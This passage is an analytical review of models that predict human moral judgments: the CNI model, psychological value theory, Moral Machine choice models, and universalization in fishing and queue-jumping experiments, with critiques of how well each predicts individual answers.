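The model uses three parameters to reproduce four percentages, so it can fail to fit the data. Under the model, consequences must make the same difference whether the norm forbids action or requires it. In the example, the difference is 30 percentage points in both cases, which is the value of C. Process dissociation has no comparable check.

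Gawronski and colleagues used the model in eight studies of how gender, distraction, question wording and psychopathy affect judgments. As with process dissociation, they fitted the parameters to people's answers and did not test them on held-out answers from the same people. Switch and Footbridge again fall in the same row of the table, so a single set of parameters for Ana can't predict that she will accept one and refuse the other.

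Baron and Goodwin (2020) criticized the model in *Consequences, Norms, and Inaction*. They argued that a preference for inaction partly explains deontological answers, so the model should not treat it as a separate alternative to them. They also argued that participants often disagree with the researchers about which outcome is worse or what the norm requires. Suppose Ana thinks an act does more good than harm, but the researchers have classified it as doing more harm than good. If she chooses to act because of the consequences, the model will count her answer as evidence that she ignores them. Gawronski and colleagues defended the model in a reply the same year.

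In *Invariance Violations and the CNI Model of Moral Judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2024) later tested the CNI model's assumption that its parameters stay the same across types of dilemma. They made the test possible by allowing participants to skip a dilemma, and found that the parameters differ. This is a serious problem for prediction, because the main reason to estimate someone's parameters is to apply them to dilemmas the person hasn't answered yet.

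### Psychological value theory

Dale Cohen and colleagues propose instead that a single process produces both kinds of answer. In their psychological value theory, people facing a sacrificial dilemma try to save whoever they value more. The researchers measured these values separately from any dilemma. They told American students that a chimpanzee was worth 1,000 points and asked them to rate people and things, such as a nun, a thief or an astronaut, relative to it. The ratings for each item form a distribution, and the more two distributions overlap, the closer the two items are in value.

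Cohen and colleagues model the choice as a random walk, a stepwise version of the drift-diffusion model. In drift-diffusion, a standard model of quick decisions, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. At each step of the random walk, the model draws one value at random from each option's distribution and moves toward the option with the higher draw. The boundary it reaches determines the choice, and the number of steps determines the response time.

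In a simplified version, the walk starts b steps from each boundary and each step goes toward option A with probability p. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^b)

This is the logistic choice rule again, with the logarithm of p/(1 − p) as the difference in value and b as the slope. If b is 5 and p is 0.6, the model chooses A 88 percent of the time and takes 19 steps on average. If the options are closer in value and p is 0.55, it chooses A only 73 percent of the time and takes 23 steps on average. Difficult choices are therefore less predictable and slower, and the slowing fits the response times that Christensen and colleagues found.

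The model represents a reluctance to act by starting the walk closer to the "do nothing" boundary. If the walk starts 2 steps from that boundary and 8 from the other, and p is still 0.6 in favor of the more valued person, the predicted chance of saving that person is 98 percent when this requires doing nothing, but only 57 percent when it requires action.

*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* reports a test of the theory across countries. British and Chinese students decided whether to sacrifice one person or group to save another, and the model predicted their answers from the American students' ratings. The table shows the share of variation the model explained (r²). The cross-validated figures come from testing the model on data that weren't used to fit it.

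| Participants | Who was at risk | Number analyzed | r² | Cross-validated r² | Shift toward doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | Individuals | 32 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% |
| British | Groups of 1 to 53 | 58 | 0.91 | 0.89 | None in the chosen model |
| Chinese | Groups of 1 to 53 | 39 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 57% |

The difference in the number of people on each side explained only 34 percent of the variation in British choices about groups and 31 percent in Chinese ones. Who the people were mattered much more. Values collected in another country predicted the Chinese choices well (r² = 0.93), but only after the researchers adjusted for the Chinese students' reluctance to act, which they estimated from the Chinese answers themselves. Without that adjustment, r² fell to 0.32.

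All of these figures measure aggregate fit. The researchers sorted the dilemmas by how much the two values overlapped and by whether saving the more valued side required action. They compared the model with the average choice and response time in each category, but did not report how often it predicted a particular student's answer. Under the theory, average responses are highly predictable even though any single response is not.

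The theory assumes that people share much the same values and answer differently mainly because the walk is random. If this were true of a dilemma that divides people evenly, each person would change sides about half the time when asked again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found reversals in only 10 percent of cases for their footbridge dilemma. Their participants may have been less evenly divided, and some may have remembered their first answers, but much of the gap is more likely due to lasting differences between people. The cross-cultural study could easily have missed such differences. It excluded six British students as inattentive because they chose the more valued option no more often than chance, a rule that would also have excluded attentive students with very different values.

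People may also lack fixed values that a rating task can measure. *Moral preference reversals* describes experiments in which the act people considered better depended on how they expressed their judgment. When they did a matching task instead of choosing between the acts or rating them, they more often judged directly killing one person to save many as better than indirectly killing one to save a few.

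The cross-cultural dilemmas did not vary how the victim would die, so they can't explain the gap between Switch and Footbridge. Cohen and Quinlan examined this gap in three further experiments, varying whether the participant or someone else had to do the killing and whether it involved strangling. In later experiments, the person at risk would be tortured to death over three days, or the participant would kill with a painless injection. They reasoned that torture makes failing to act worse and that a painless method makes a mistaken killing less bad, so both should reduce the reluctance to act.

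Cohen and Quinlan report that a bias parameter accounts for how choices change across such versions. The bias can be a head start for one option, as in the example above, or a constant advantage at every step, and response times help distinguish the two. But the size of the bias comes from fitting the model to people's answers. For a new version of the dilemma, the reasoning about costs predicts which way the bias should move but not how far. This limitation is close to Cohen and Quinlan's own complaint about dual-process theory.

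### Traits and other measures

Personality might predict who will accept a sacrifice, even without their earlier answers. Christensen and colleagues gave their 43 students questionnaires on empathy, emotional sensitivity, personality and thinking style. Their ten scores together explained 50.5 percent of the variation in the students' average ratings. Students with higher emotional sensitivity were less willing to cause harm, while more agreeable and more conscientious students were more willing. The other seven scores had no significant effect.

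The ten predictors would almost certainly explain less than 50.5 percent of the variation among new people. With only about 40 students, ten sets of random numbers would explain around a quarter of the variation, and the usual correction for this lowers the result to about a third. The researchers did not report a test on people left out of the analysis. They also predicted each student's average over 46 dilemmas, which is steadier than a single answer and doesn't show which sacrifices the student accepts.

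Other measures predict how judgments differ between dilemmas better than how they differ between people. A separate group of 62 students rated how emotionally arousing each of the 46 dilemmas was, and these ratings explained 34 percent of the differences between the dilemmas' average judgments. People were less willing to cause harm in the more arousing dilemmas. The ratings help predict which sacrifices most people will refuse, but they give the same prediction for everyone.

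Antisocial traits such as psychopathy also predict acceptance of sacrificial harm, a finding that the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* on moral dilemmas describes as robust. Cushman reviews studies that used a more specific measure, asking people how upset they would feel in various situations. These involved either a harmless act that looks harmful, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, or an injury without such an act, such as watching a football player break a leg. Distress at the acts strongly predicted rejection of sacrifices in trolley-type dilemmas, even when people did the two tasks two years apart, whereas distress at the injuries predicted it weakly or not at all.

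## Predicting choices in the Moral Machine

Researchers who study trolley-type dilemmas rarely check whether a model predicts held-out answers. The Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars that supplied Kim and colleagues' data, has collected enough answers to make such tests easy. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories.

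In each dilemma, the car will kill one of two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor chooses which. The 20 types of character include a girl, an old man, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas. Two focus on each of six contrasts: young and old, female and male, fit and large, high and low status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. The remaining dilemma is completely random. The website also varies which group is in the car's path, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

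Visitors' strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Since one group always dies, visitors saved the younger group in about 75 percent of dilemmas between young and old, and a model that always predicts that choice would be right about as often.

Knowing a visitor's background would improve these predictions very little. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference or shifted one by as much as 0.1, on the scale where the preference for saving the young is 0.49. Men and women both tended to save female characters, though women did so more strongly. A model needs a visitor's answers to other dilemmas to predict when that visitor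 will depart from the majority.

### Adding up the characters

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths tested models without any information about the visitor in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They used 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car threatens two groups of pedestrians. Their main model gives each group a value by adding up weights:

v_side = Σ u_i l_i + Σ λ_m f_m

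Here l_i is the number of characters of type i in the group, and u_i is the value of one such character. The second sum covers moral principles. If principle m applies to the group, f_m is 1 and the model adds the weight λ_m. The first version has two principles: a penalty if the car has to swerve to save the group, and a penalty if the group is crossing illegally. The logistic choice rule then gives the probability of saving each group.

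Suppose the car will hit a girl unless it swerves and kills an old woman, and there is no crossing signal. One version of the model gives weights of 1.29 to a girl, 0.37 to an old woman and −0.27 to swerving. Saving the girl requires swerving, so it scores 1.29 − 0.27 = 1.02, while saving the old woman scores 0.37. The difference of 0.65 gives a 66 percent chance that a visitor saves the girl, leaving aside small adjustments for combinations of characters. In the data, 84 percent of visitors saved her, so the model predicts the majority choice correctly but underestimates the size of the majority.

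The researchers fitted each model to about 80 percent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so every test involved a new dilemma and a visitor about whom the model had no information. The model predicted 63.0 percent of decisions correctly with the two principles alone, 71.9 percent with character values alone, and 75.6 percent with both (the "hybrid model"). *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier analysis of 12.5 million decisions by the same researchers, reports that a model treating all characters as equally valuable was correct only 57.1 percent of the time.

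They also trained a neural network, which can learn almost any pattern linking a dilemma to people's choices. Its inputs are the characters on each side, the car's path and the crossing signal. It reached 76.8 percent accuracy, but it has more than 3,000 parameters, compared with the hybrid model's 22. It also needed a lot of data. In the earlier analysis, networks predicted better than the weighted-sum models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions, far more than a laboratory experiment usually collects.

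### Scientific regret minimization

The network's 1.2-point lead over the hybrid model means that the hybrid model misses some predictable pattern in people's choices. The dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from the data may not reveal that pattern, because with so many dilemmas the largest gaps are often flukes. The largest gap came from a dilemma in which the car could kill either four humans or a dog and three cats. Of the 649 people who answered, 99.4 percent chose to kill the humans, compared with 11 to 26 percent in 44 similar dilemmas. Sampling error can't produce a gap that large with 649 independent answers, so careless or automated responses are a more likely explanation. Changing the model to fit this result would have made it worse.

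Agrawal and colleagues' solution, scientific regret minimization, is to compare the simple model with the neural network instead of the data. Let f be people's true tendency to choose an option in a given dilemma, y the observed answer, g the simple model's prediction and f̂ the network's prediction. The average squared gap between the simple model and the data is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

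where σ² is the noise in people's answers. The gap between the simple model and the network is

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

Both formulas start with the simple model's real error. The first adds noise (σ²), while the second adds terms that depend on the network's own error, which shrinks as the network learns from more data. Once these terms are smaller than σ², the network is a better guide than the data to what the simple model gets wrong. Researchers can't observe f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had reached this point when the network began to outperform the simple model.

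The researchers first train the network and fit the simple model to the same decisions. They then list the dilemmas where their predictions differ most, look for something these dilemmas have in common, and add it to the simple model as a new feature. They refit the simple model and repeat the process until it performs about as well as the network.

In the first round, many of the largest disagreements involved a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one example from the earlier analysis, a car is heading toward a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, while a cat is crossing legally on the other side. Seventy-eight percent of visitors saved the woman. The network predicted 80 percent, but the weighted-sum model predicted 41 percent because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People apparently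 treated a choice between humans and animals as a special case, so the researchers added a bonus for the human side in such dilemmas.

Another group of disagreements involved choices between old and young people. When a girl in the car's path was crossing illegally and an old woman was crossing legally, the hybrid model predicted a 36 percent chance that a visitor would save the girl, but 66 percent of visitors saved her. The researchers added to the model all six contrasts built into the website, including humans against animals and old against young. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and combinations of these contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's path.

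After four rounds, the model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8 percent. Each of its weights has a readable meaning, but there are more than 200 of them. For comparison, the researchers tried an automatic search that started with 1,562 features and combinations of features and dropped those whose effects were too uncertain. It reached only about 76 percent accuracy, slightly below the regret-minimization model after its first round.

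### Testing the new effects on other people

Features found by searching through a dataset may reflect chance patterns in it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore registered predictions about three of the effects in advance and tested them on 2,086 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

The first prediction was that people would be less willing to save a criminal over a dog than to save other humans over a dog. Between 63 and 78 percent saved the criminal, depending on the crossing signal and the car's path, while 79 to 91 percent saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

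The third prediction was that, in dilemmas without a crossing signal, people would treat a man or a large person in the car's path almost like someone crossing illegally, but would give a woman or an athlete the benefit of the doubt. All eight comparisons came out as predicted. For example, when the car was heading toward a man and could kill a woman instead, 14 percent saved the man if there was no signal, compared with an average of 25 percent across the legal and illegal versions.

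The evidence for the second prediction is less clear. In the Moral Machine data, visitors were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally alone than of children who did so with an adult. Three of the four differences that the researchers predicted from this pattern were significant in the experiment. But the percentages in their supplement show the opposite pattern, with participants saving children less often when the children were alone. Either two column headings are swapped, or the experiment contradicts the original finding.

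The experiments also show that a model fitted to the website's visitors can be wrong about other groups. Mechanical Turk participants shared the visitors' relative reluctance to save criminals, but most saved the criminal over the dog in all six versions of the dilemma. In three of those versions, most Moral Machine visitors had saved the dog, so a model that had learned the visitors' choices perfectly would have wrongly predicted that most Mechanical Turk participants would do the same.

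### How close the models come to the crowd ceiling

Agrawal and colleagues estimated the best possible accuracy with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer to each dilemma. It was right 80.4 percent of the time. The table below shows each model's completeness, with a coin flip (50 percent) as the baseline and 80.4 percent as the ceiling.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
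| Two principles only ("deontological") | 63.0% | 0.631 | 43% |
| Character values only ("utilitarian") | 71.9% | 0.779 | 72% |
| Both (hybrid) | 75.6% | 0.814 | 84% |
| Hybrid with six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 | 86% |
| Final weighted-sum model | 76.8% | 0.830 | 88% |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 | 88% |
| Lookup table | 80.4% | 0.890 | 100% |

A coin flip is an easy baseline to beat. With the hybrid model as the baseline instead, the final model closes only a quarter of the remaining gap (1.2 of 4.8 points).

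The true crowd ceiling is probably lower than 80.4 percent, because the researchers scored the table on the same answers they used to build it. Suppose three people answer a dilemma by flipping coins. On average, no model can predict more than half of their answers. But a table that looks up the most common of the three answers will match 75 percent of them on average, since at least two always agree. The same problem affects any dilemma with few answers. Fitting unusual results, such as the 649 people who sacrificed four humans, also raises the table's score. The network may therefore be closer to the true crowd ceiling than 88 percent suggests.

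The network also predicts average answers well. The best-fitting line between the predicted and observed shares for each dilemma had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, very close to the 1 and 0 that perfect predictions would produce. But the network was wrong about 23 percent of individual decisions, since it gives every visitor the same prediction for a dilemma.

A model that knows the visitor's other answers is limited only by the person ceiling, which can't be estimated from the Moral Machine data. The website draws 12 of the 13 dilemmas in a session from about 26 million possibilities, so visitors almost never see the same one twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest of six sacrificial dilemmas implied a ceiling of 86 to 92 percent. If that range also held for the Moral Machine, the network's accuracy would be 64 to 74 percent of the way from a coin flip to the ceiling. This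 estimate is rough because visitors playing an online game may answer less consistently than paid study participants.

### Learning a person's weights from eight answers

Kim and colleagues tried to predict what the crowd models leave out. Their model starts from a list, Θ, of the characters and circumstances in each outcome. A table of zeros and ones, A, converts this list into 18 more general features. A girl, for example, counts as female, young and human. If person i gives these features the weights w_i, the value of an outcome to that person is

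v = w_i · AΘ

and the logistic choice rule again gives the probability of each choice. Sharing features between characters makes each answer more informative. A choice to save a girl is also evidence about how the person values boys, because both count as young.

Even so, only two of the dilemmas in a session focus on age, and the eight used for training may include neither of them. The model fills such gaps from the group's average, around which it assumes a bell-shaped distribution of individual weights:

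w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

The group's average weights are w_g, and the matrix Σ_g describes how much people differ on each weight and which weights tend to go together. The model estimates the individual and group weights together using Bayes' rule, which assigns higher probability to weights that make the observed answers likely and are also common in the group. It is a hierarchical Bayesian model because it treats individuals as members of a group.

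A simplified example with one weight shows how much the group matters. Suppose that the average weight on youth is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. Ana's own answers suggest a weight of 2, but with so few of them the standard error is 1.5. The best estimate combines the two numbers, each weighted by 1 divided by its squared uncertainty:

(0.8/0.5² + 2/1.5²) / (1/0.5² + 1/1.5²) = 0.92

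Ana's answers have moved the estimate only a tenth of the way from the group's average to 2. With ten times as many answers that implied the same value, her standard error would fall to about 0.47 and the estimate would rise to 1.43. Using other people's answers to help estimate one person's values in this way is called pooling. It keeps a few answers from swaying the estimate too much, but it also makes people with unusual values look more typical than they are.

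Kim and colleagues drew groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from a sample of 10,000 visitors. They compared the full model with three simpler ones:

- one set of weights for everyone, with a separate weight for each type of character
- one set of weights for everyone, with the 18 general features
- separate weights for each person on the 18 features, without any pooling

The difference between the first two models shows how much the general features improve predictions. The full model's lead over the second shows how much individual weights help, and its lead over the third shows how much pooling helps. The full model became more accurate as the group grew, but the version without pooling did not, because it doesn't use other people's answers to predict Ana's.

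Kim and colleagues published the accuracies only as a graph, without exact numbers, so it's hard to say how large each gain was or to compare the model with Agrawal and colleagues' results. The comparisons also don't fully separate the gains because, unlike the second model, the full model learns which weights tend to go together, which could account for part of its lead. Even the largest group provided only 1,024 answers for training, so the test doesn't show how much individual weights would add to a crowd model fitted to millions of decisions.

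Among 1,727 American visitors, decisions took longer when the model's probability of swerving was close to one half, as the random-walk model predicts for close choices. This is a further sign that the estimated values were meaningful.

### Do the assumptions matter?

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, criticized the assumption that people's values cluster closely around a group average. Sivill also doubted that people playing an online game take the dilemmas seriously, and tested the hierarchical model on data from a German laboratory study instead. In that study, 201 people drove a car in virtual reality and chose which of two lanes to steer into. The people they could hit differed in age and number, and in some cases the drivers could sacrifice themselves.

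The model predicted 82 percent of held-out choices. This figure can't be compared directly with the 76.8 percent for the Moral Machine, because the scenarios were different and Sivill did not report how often predicting the majority's answer every time would have been right. Comparisons within the study are more informative. Accuracy improved when Sivill allowed people's values to vary more widely around the average, which supports the criticism.

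Accuracy rose further, to 85.5 percent, when Sivill used participants' ratings of how much they agreed with general statements, such as that protecting oneself should come before protecting others. The model averaged these ratings with the group's weights to get a starting point for each person. This suggests that asking people about their principles can help predict their choices. But participants rated the statements after driving, so some may have been describing what they had just done. A fair test of prediction would require collecting the ratings first.

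Sivill then applied the method to 20 other moral dilemmas, on subjects ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. The features from the driving study did not fit these dilemmas, so Sivill designed new ones and estimated new weights. Accuracy increased with the number of features up to seven and then declined, and the fitting procedure failed with eleven. The method transferred to the new dilemmas, but nobody's weights from the driving task predicted their answers to them.

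Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, investigated whether a neural network could replace the hierarchical model. They simulated participants with computer-generated weights and used Kim and colleagues' formula to produce the participants' answers. Unlike with real data, they could therefore calculate the accuracy of a model given each person's exact weights, which is the person ceiling for the simulated population.

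The network outperformed the hierarchical model when the population's weights were heavily skewed instead of bell-shaped, even though it used no information about the individual. Training it further on eight of a person's answers did not significantly improve its accuracy. The hierarchical model always did better than a model that used only the person's own answers. In these simulations, then, information about the group improved predictions more than eight answers from the individual did. Whether this holds for real people depends on how much their values differ. Wiedeman and colleagues chose the amount of variation in the simulations themselves, basing it roughly on Kim and colleagues' estimates for 99 Danish visitors.

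### Scoring people against ethical theories

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, described individual visitors without estimating any weights. They took 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas and scored each one against six ethical principles. A person's score for a principle is the percentage of their choices that clearly follow it. If the principle doesn't favor either option, the choice counts as ambiguous.

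One principle is to save the most human lives, and another is to save the most years of life. For the second, the researchers assumed that children are 10 years old, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that anyone saved would live to 85. Saving one child preserves 75 years, while saving two seniors preserves 50, so someone who saves the child follows the second principle and violates the first. But if the choice is between two children and one senior, both principles favor the children, so the answer doesn't show which principle the person had in mind.

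Kuilman and colleagues used the scores to compare voting systems for choosing between ethical principles, and did not test whether the scores predict anyone's answers. In principle, a simple test could calculate each person's scores from eight dilemmas and use them to predict that person's answers to the other five. But the scores leave out gender, fitness and social status, which influenced visitors' choices, so they would probably miss some predictable answers.

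### From countries back to individuals

Some recent work with these data doesn't model individuals. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) follows Kim and colleagues in using weights on moral features, but estimates one set of 24 weights for each of 137 countries and treats each country as a single voter. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 dilemmas, calculates their preferences on nine factors, and measures how far these are from average human preferences.

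The website has data for a stronger test of individual prediction, because some people answered far more than 13 dilemmas. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses respondents with between 100 and 500 answers, after screening out bots. With that many answers, a researcher could estimate a person's weights while relying much less on group data, and still hold back dozens of answers for testing. People who answer hundreds of dilemmas may not be typical, but researchers could use their answers to measure how far a model can exceed the crowd ceiling when it has more than eight answers to learn from.

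## Predicting judgments about overfishing and queue-jumping

In the Moral Machine models, everyone judges by adding up weighted features, and people differ only in their weights. Experiments on overfishing and queue-jumping suggest that people also differ in how they judge. One person may apply a rule to a story, while another asks what would happen if everyone acted that way.

### The fishing story

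Levine and colleagues tested their contractualist model with a story about 20 vacationers who fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, no harm is done, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. One vacationer, John, wants to use the hook. He has spoken to all the others and knows that none of them will use it. In the low-interest version, the others are content with the fish they have. In the high-interest version, they would all like to catch more, but each has decided against using the hook out of concern for the lake.

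John's hook harms nobody in either version and no rule forbids it, so models based on outcomes or rules predict the same answer to both. The contractualist model predicts different answers because it assumes that people universalize, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Becoming a dentist passes this test even though society would collapse if everyone did it, because everyone already feels free to become one and few people want to. In the fishing story, the model's prediction therefore depends on n, the number of people who would use the hook if they saw nothing wrong with it.

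The model compares how well things go for the group when nobody uses the hook, U(0), with how well they go when all n interested people use it, U(n):

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

This is the logistic choice rule. The parameter τ sets how strongly the comparison affects the judgment, and β sets which way people lean when the two outcomes are equally good.

Suppose τ is 3, β is −1, and the value of the lake is 0 if it stays healthy and −1 if it collapses. If two people are interested and the lake can support four, U(2) is 0 and the model gives a 73 percent chance that a participant accepts John's act. If eight are interested, U(8) is −1 and the chance falls to 12 percent. But if the lake can support ten, eight interested people would do no harm, and the chance is 73 percent again. A model based on actual outcomes compares nobody using the hook with John alone using it,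 so with the same parameters it gives 73 percent in all three cases.

In the experiment, 76 percent of participants accepted John's act in the low-interest version and 44 percent in the high-interest version. This difference also counts against a more pessimistic outcome-based model, in which people assume that everyone who is interested will eventually use the hook. Under that assumption, John's act matters only if the number of interested people is near the tipping point. With 19 others interested, the fish would be lost whatever John did, so the model predicts that people will accept his act.

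Levine and colleagues also tested whether participants had instead inferred from the others' restraint that the community disapproved of the hook. They kept everyone interested in the hook but unwilling to use it, and changed only whether it could harm the lake. When widespread use would cause a collapse, 51 percent accepted John's act, compared with 93 percent when any number of people could use the hook safely. A model based only on the community's disapproval predicts no difference. All of these results compare the averages of separate groups, so they show that universalization affects some people's judgments, but not which people's.

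### Individual answers to the fishing story

The researchers asked each participant about the same story six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested. Some participants read that the harm began at about four users, and others that it began at about ten. Of the 350 people who passed the comprehension checks (half of those recruited), 55 percent accepted John's act every time and 18 percent rejected it every time. The remaining 27 percent changed their answer with the number of interested people. On average, their acceptance fell most sharply at the threshold they had read about, as universalization predicts.

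At least 55 percent of participants therefore accepted John's act at every level of interest, so the majority baseline always predicts "acceptable." Universalization best explains how the average judgment changes with the number of interested people, but a model that applied it to everyone would predict individual judgments less accurately than this baseline. Suppose all of the 27 percent switch exactly at the threshold. Across the numbers used in the experiment, always predicting "acceptable" would be right 68.5 percent of the time, while predicting "acceptable" below the threshold and "unacceptable" above it would be right 63.5 percent of the time.

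In this idealized population, a model could identify each person's method and predict all their other answers from just two earlier answers, one below the threshold and one above it. Someone who accepts the act both times always accepts it, someone who rejects it both times always rejects it, and someone who switches is universalizing. Two answers from the same side of the threshold would not distinguish people who universalize from the others. Levine and colleagues did not test whether individuals' earlier answers predict their held-out answers in this way.

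Some of the 27 percent may simply have been inconsistent. If every participant had a fixed opinion but slipped on 5 percent of answers, 26 percent would slip at least once in six answers. But slips can't explain why acceptance fell at the threshold, or why separate groups differed by 32 points in the earlier experiment. Inconsistency was a bigger problem in a simpler version for children aged 4 to 11, who heard two stories each. Twenty-six of 180 children switched in the predicted direction, but 11 switched in the opposite direction. If slips go both ways equally often, only about 15 children, or 8 percent, switched because of universalization.

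The researchers also fitted their formula to the answers of the 27 percent, using one pair of parameters for the whole group. The fit improved when they replaced the utilities described in the story with other participants' ratings of how good or bad each outcome would be. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, fell from 621 to 609. This comparison covers only one type of person and two versions of universalization. The researchers did not report comparable scores for the outcome-based and rule-based models, so the evidence against those models comes from the pattern of answers.

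The uniform answers count against universalization as an account of how everybody judges the fishing story, since it fails for most participants. Giving each person their own parameters would let the model fit these answers, because someone with a τ near zero will give much the same answer however many people are interested. But such a person isn't universalizing in any meaningful sense, and the model would then fit almost anybody.

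Levine and colleagues reply that they never proposed universalization as the only method of moral judgment, or even the main one. They chose the fishing story because other theories have trouble explaining why John's act could be wrong, so universalization is easy to detect there. They think people use several methods, and those who gave uniform answers may have relied on rules, norms or outcomes. The 18 percent who always rejected the act may have been thinking about outcomes, since 14.6 percent of a separate group believed that even one person using the hook would make things worse.

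This is a reasonable defense of the theory, and a mixture of methods fits the answers better than universalization alone. To predict individual responses, however, a mixture must also specify who uses which method. The researchers leave open whether the choice of method is a stable trait or varies over time in the same person.

### When people may skip the line

The fishing story has no rule to break, but Awad and colleagues studied a familiar rule, "no cutting in line," and asked when people allow exceptions. They used answers from 301 people, each of whom read about a line at a deli, outside a bathroom or at airport security. The study included 25 reasons for skipping the line across the three places.

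About 85 percent of participants let a deli customer who had dropped a spoon ask for another without waiting. Only 56 percent allowed this for a refill of tap water, 31 percent for a second soda and 21 percent for a sandwich. The soda would hold up the line about as long as the water, so the delay alone doesn't explain the difference. A rule that people must wait only if they want the main service, which at the deli means buying something, doesn't explain all the responses either. While 89 percent let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar go first, only 31 percent did so for someone extremely hungry after fasting for a medical test.

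Participants also estimated how skipping the line would affect the person doing it, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line combined. They rated how likely the situation was and how things would go if everyone in that situation skipped the line, which was the measure of universalization. Of all these ratings, the universalization rating correlated most strongly with people's judgments.

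The researchers turned these results into a model called a SEP-net, for "scenarios, evaluation and preferences." In its simplest form, it treats each rating as a vote. Suppose Ana gives the tap-water case a universalization rating of −30, which is in the lowest quarter of ratings. The model finds the people in the training data who rated that case similarly low and counts their majority judgment as one vote. It does the same for her other ratings, except the one for the person skipping the line, and predicts the judgment with more votes. If the votes are tied, it predicts the more common judgment for that location.

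The researchers tested how accurately the model predicted individual participants' judgments. The table compares its accuracy with that of simpler predictions and standard machine-learning methods. The accuracies of the two rules and of the majority's answer can be calculated from the share of participants who allowed each reason for skipping the line.

| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody may skip the line | 42% |
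| People may skip it unless they want the main service | 56% |
| The majority's answer to each scenario | 72% |
| Support vector machine | 71% |
| Random forest | 77% |
| XGBoost | 79% |
| SEP-net (simplest form) | 79% |

Both fixed rules do badly, which is good evidence that people make exceptions neither rule captures. The SEP-net beats the majority baseline by only about 7 points. If people were as consistent about lines as they are about sacrificial dilemmas, with a person ceiling of 86 to 92 percent, that gain would cover between a third and a half of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling. The SEP-net is only as accurate as XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, although Awad and colleagues describe their model as outperforming standard machine-learning methods. The SEP-net's advantages are that it trains faster and its reasoning is easier to follow.

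The model also requires a lot of information about the person. To predict whether Ana will let someone skip the line, it needs her ratings of the same scenario, and it would be easier to ask her for the judgment itself. Half of the participants gave their ratings after their judgments, so some may have adjusted the ratings to justify those judgments. The order made no significant difference to the judgments, but it may still have affected the ratings. A more practical test would predict Ana's judgment of a new scenario from her judgments of earlier ones.

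Ratings of how much the person skipping the line would benefit had no clear effect on judgments, even though people treated the diabetic and the hungry customer very differently. This is likely because the researchers tested the effect within each scenario. Nearly everyone can see that the diabetic's need is urgent, so need can explain why people treat the two customers differently, but not why two people disagree about the same customer.

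### Simulating what would happen if everyone left the line

In the queue study, participants had to estimate the effects of universalization themselves. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, calculated these effects with a simulation. Participants watched clips from a simple video game in which eight characters line up to collect water and one leaves the line to get it faster. The 39 maps differed in the number of water sources and the width of the paths. Participants rated the character's behavior from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable).

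To measure universalization, the researchers simulated all eight characters heading straight for the water. Everyone finishes sooner on an open map with several wells, but on a map with one narrow path they block one another and everyone takes longer. The simulated results correlated at 0.84 with other participants' estimates of what would happen. The researchers also measured the actual effects of one character leaving the line: the total time saved, the places in line and time that others lost, and the change in inequality.

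Together, the five measures correlated at 0.89 with the average rating of each map, compared with 0.84 when the researchers left out universalization. On one map, sneaking ahead reduces both the total waiting time and inequality, yet participants condemned it, apparently because it would cause chaos if everyone did it. Both correlations measure fit to average ratings rather than to individual responses. The researchers fitted and tested the model on the same 39 maps, so its correlation with ratings of new maps would probably be lower.

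The researchers then ran the same analysis on each participant's ratings separately. Universalization was a significant predictor for 64 percent of people, places lost for 59 percent, total time saved for 51 percent, time lost for 31 percent and inequality for 26 percent. On average, about 2.3 of these measures were significant per participant, which suggests that many people combine methods instead of choosing one, but these figures don't show how accurately the measures predict a person's ratings.

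### Virtual bargaining

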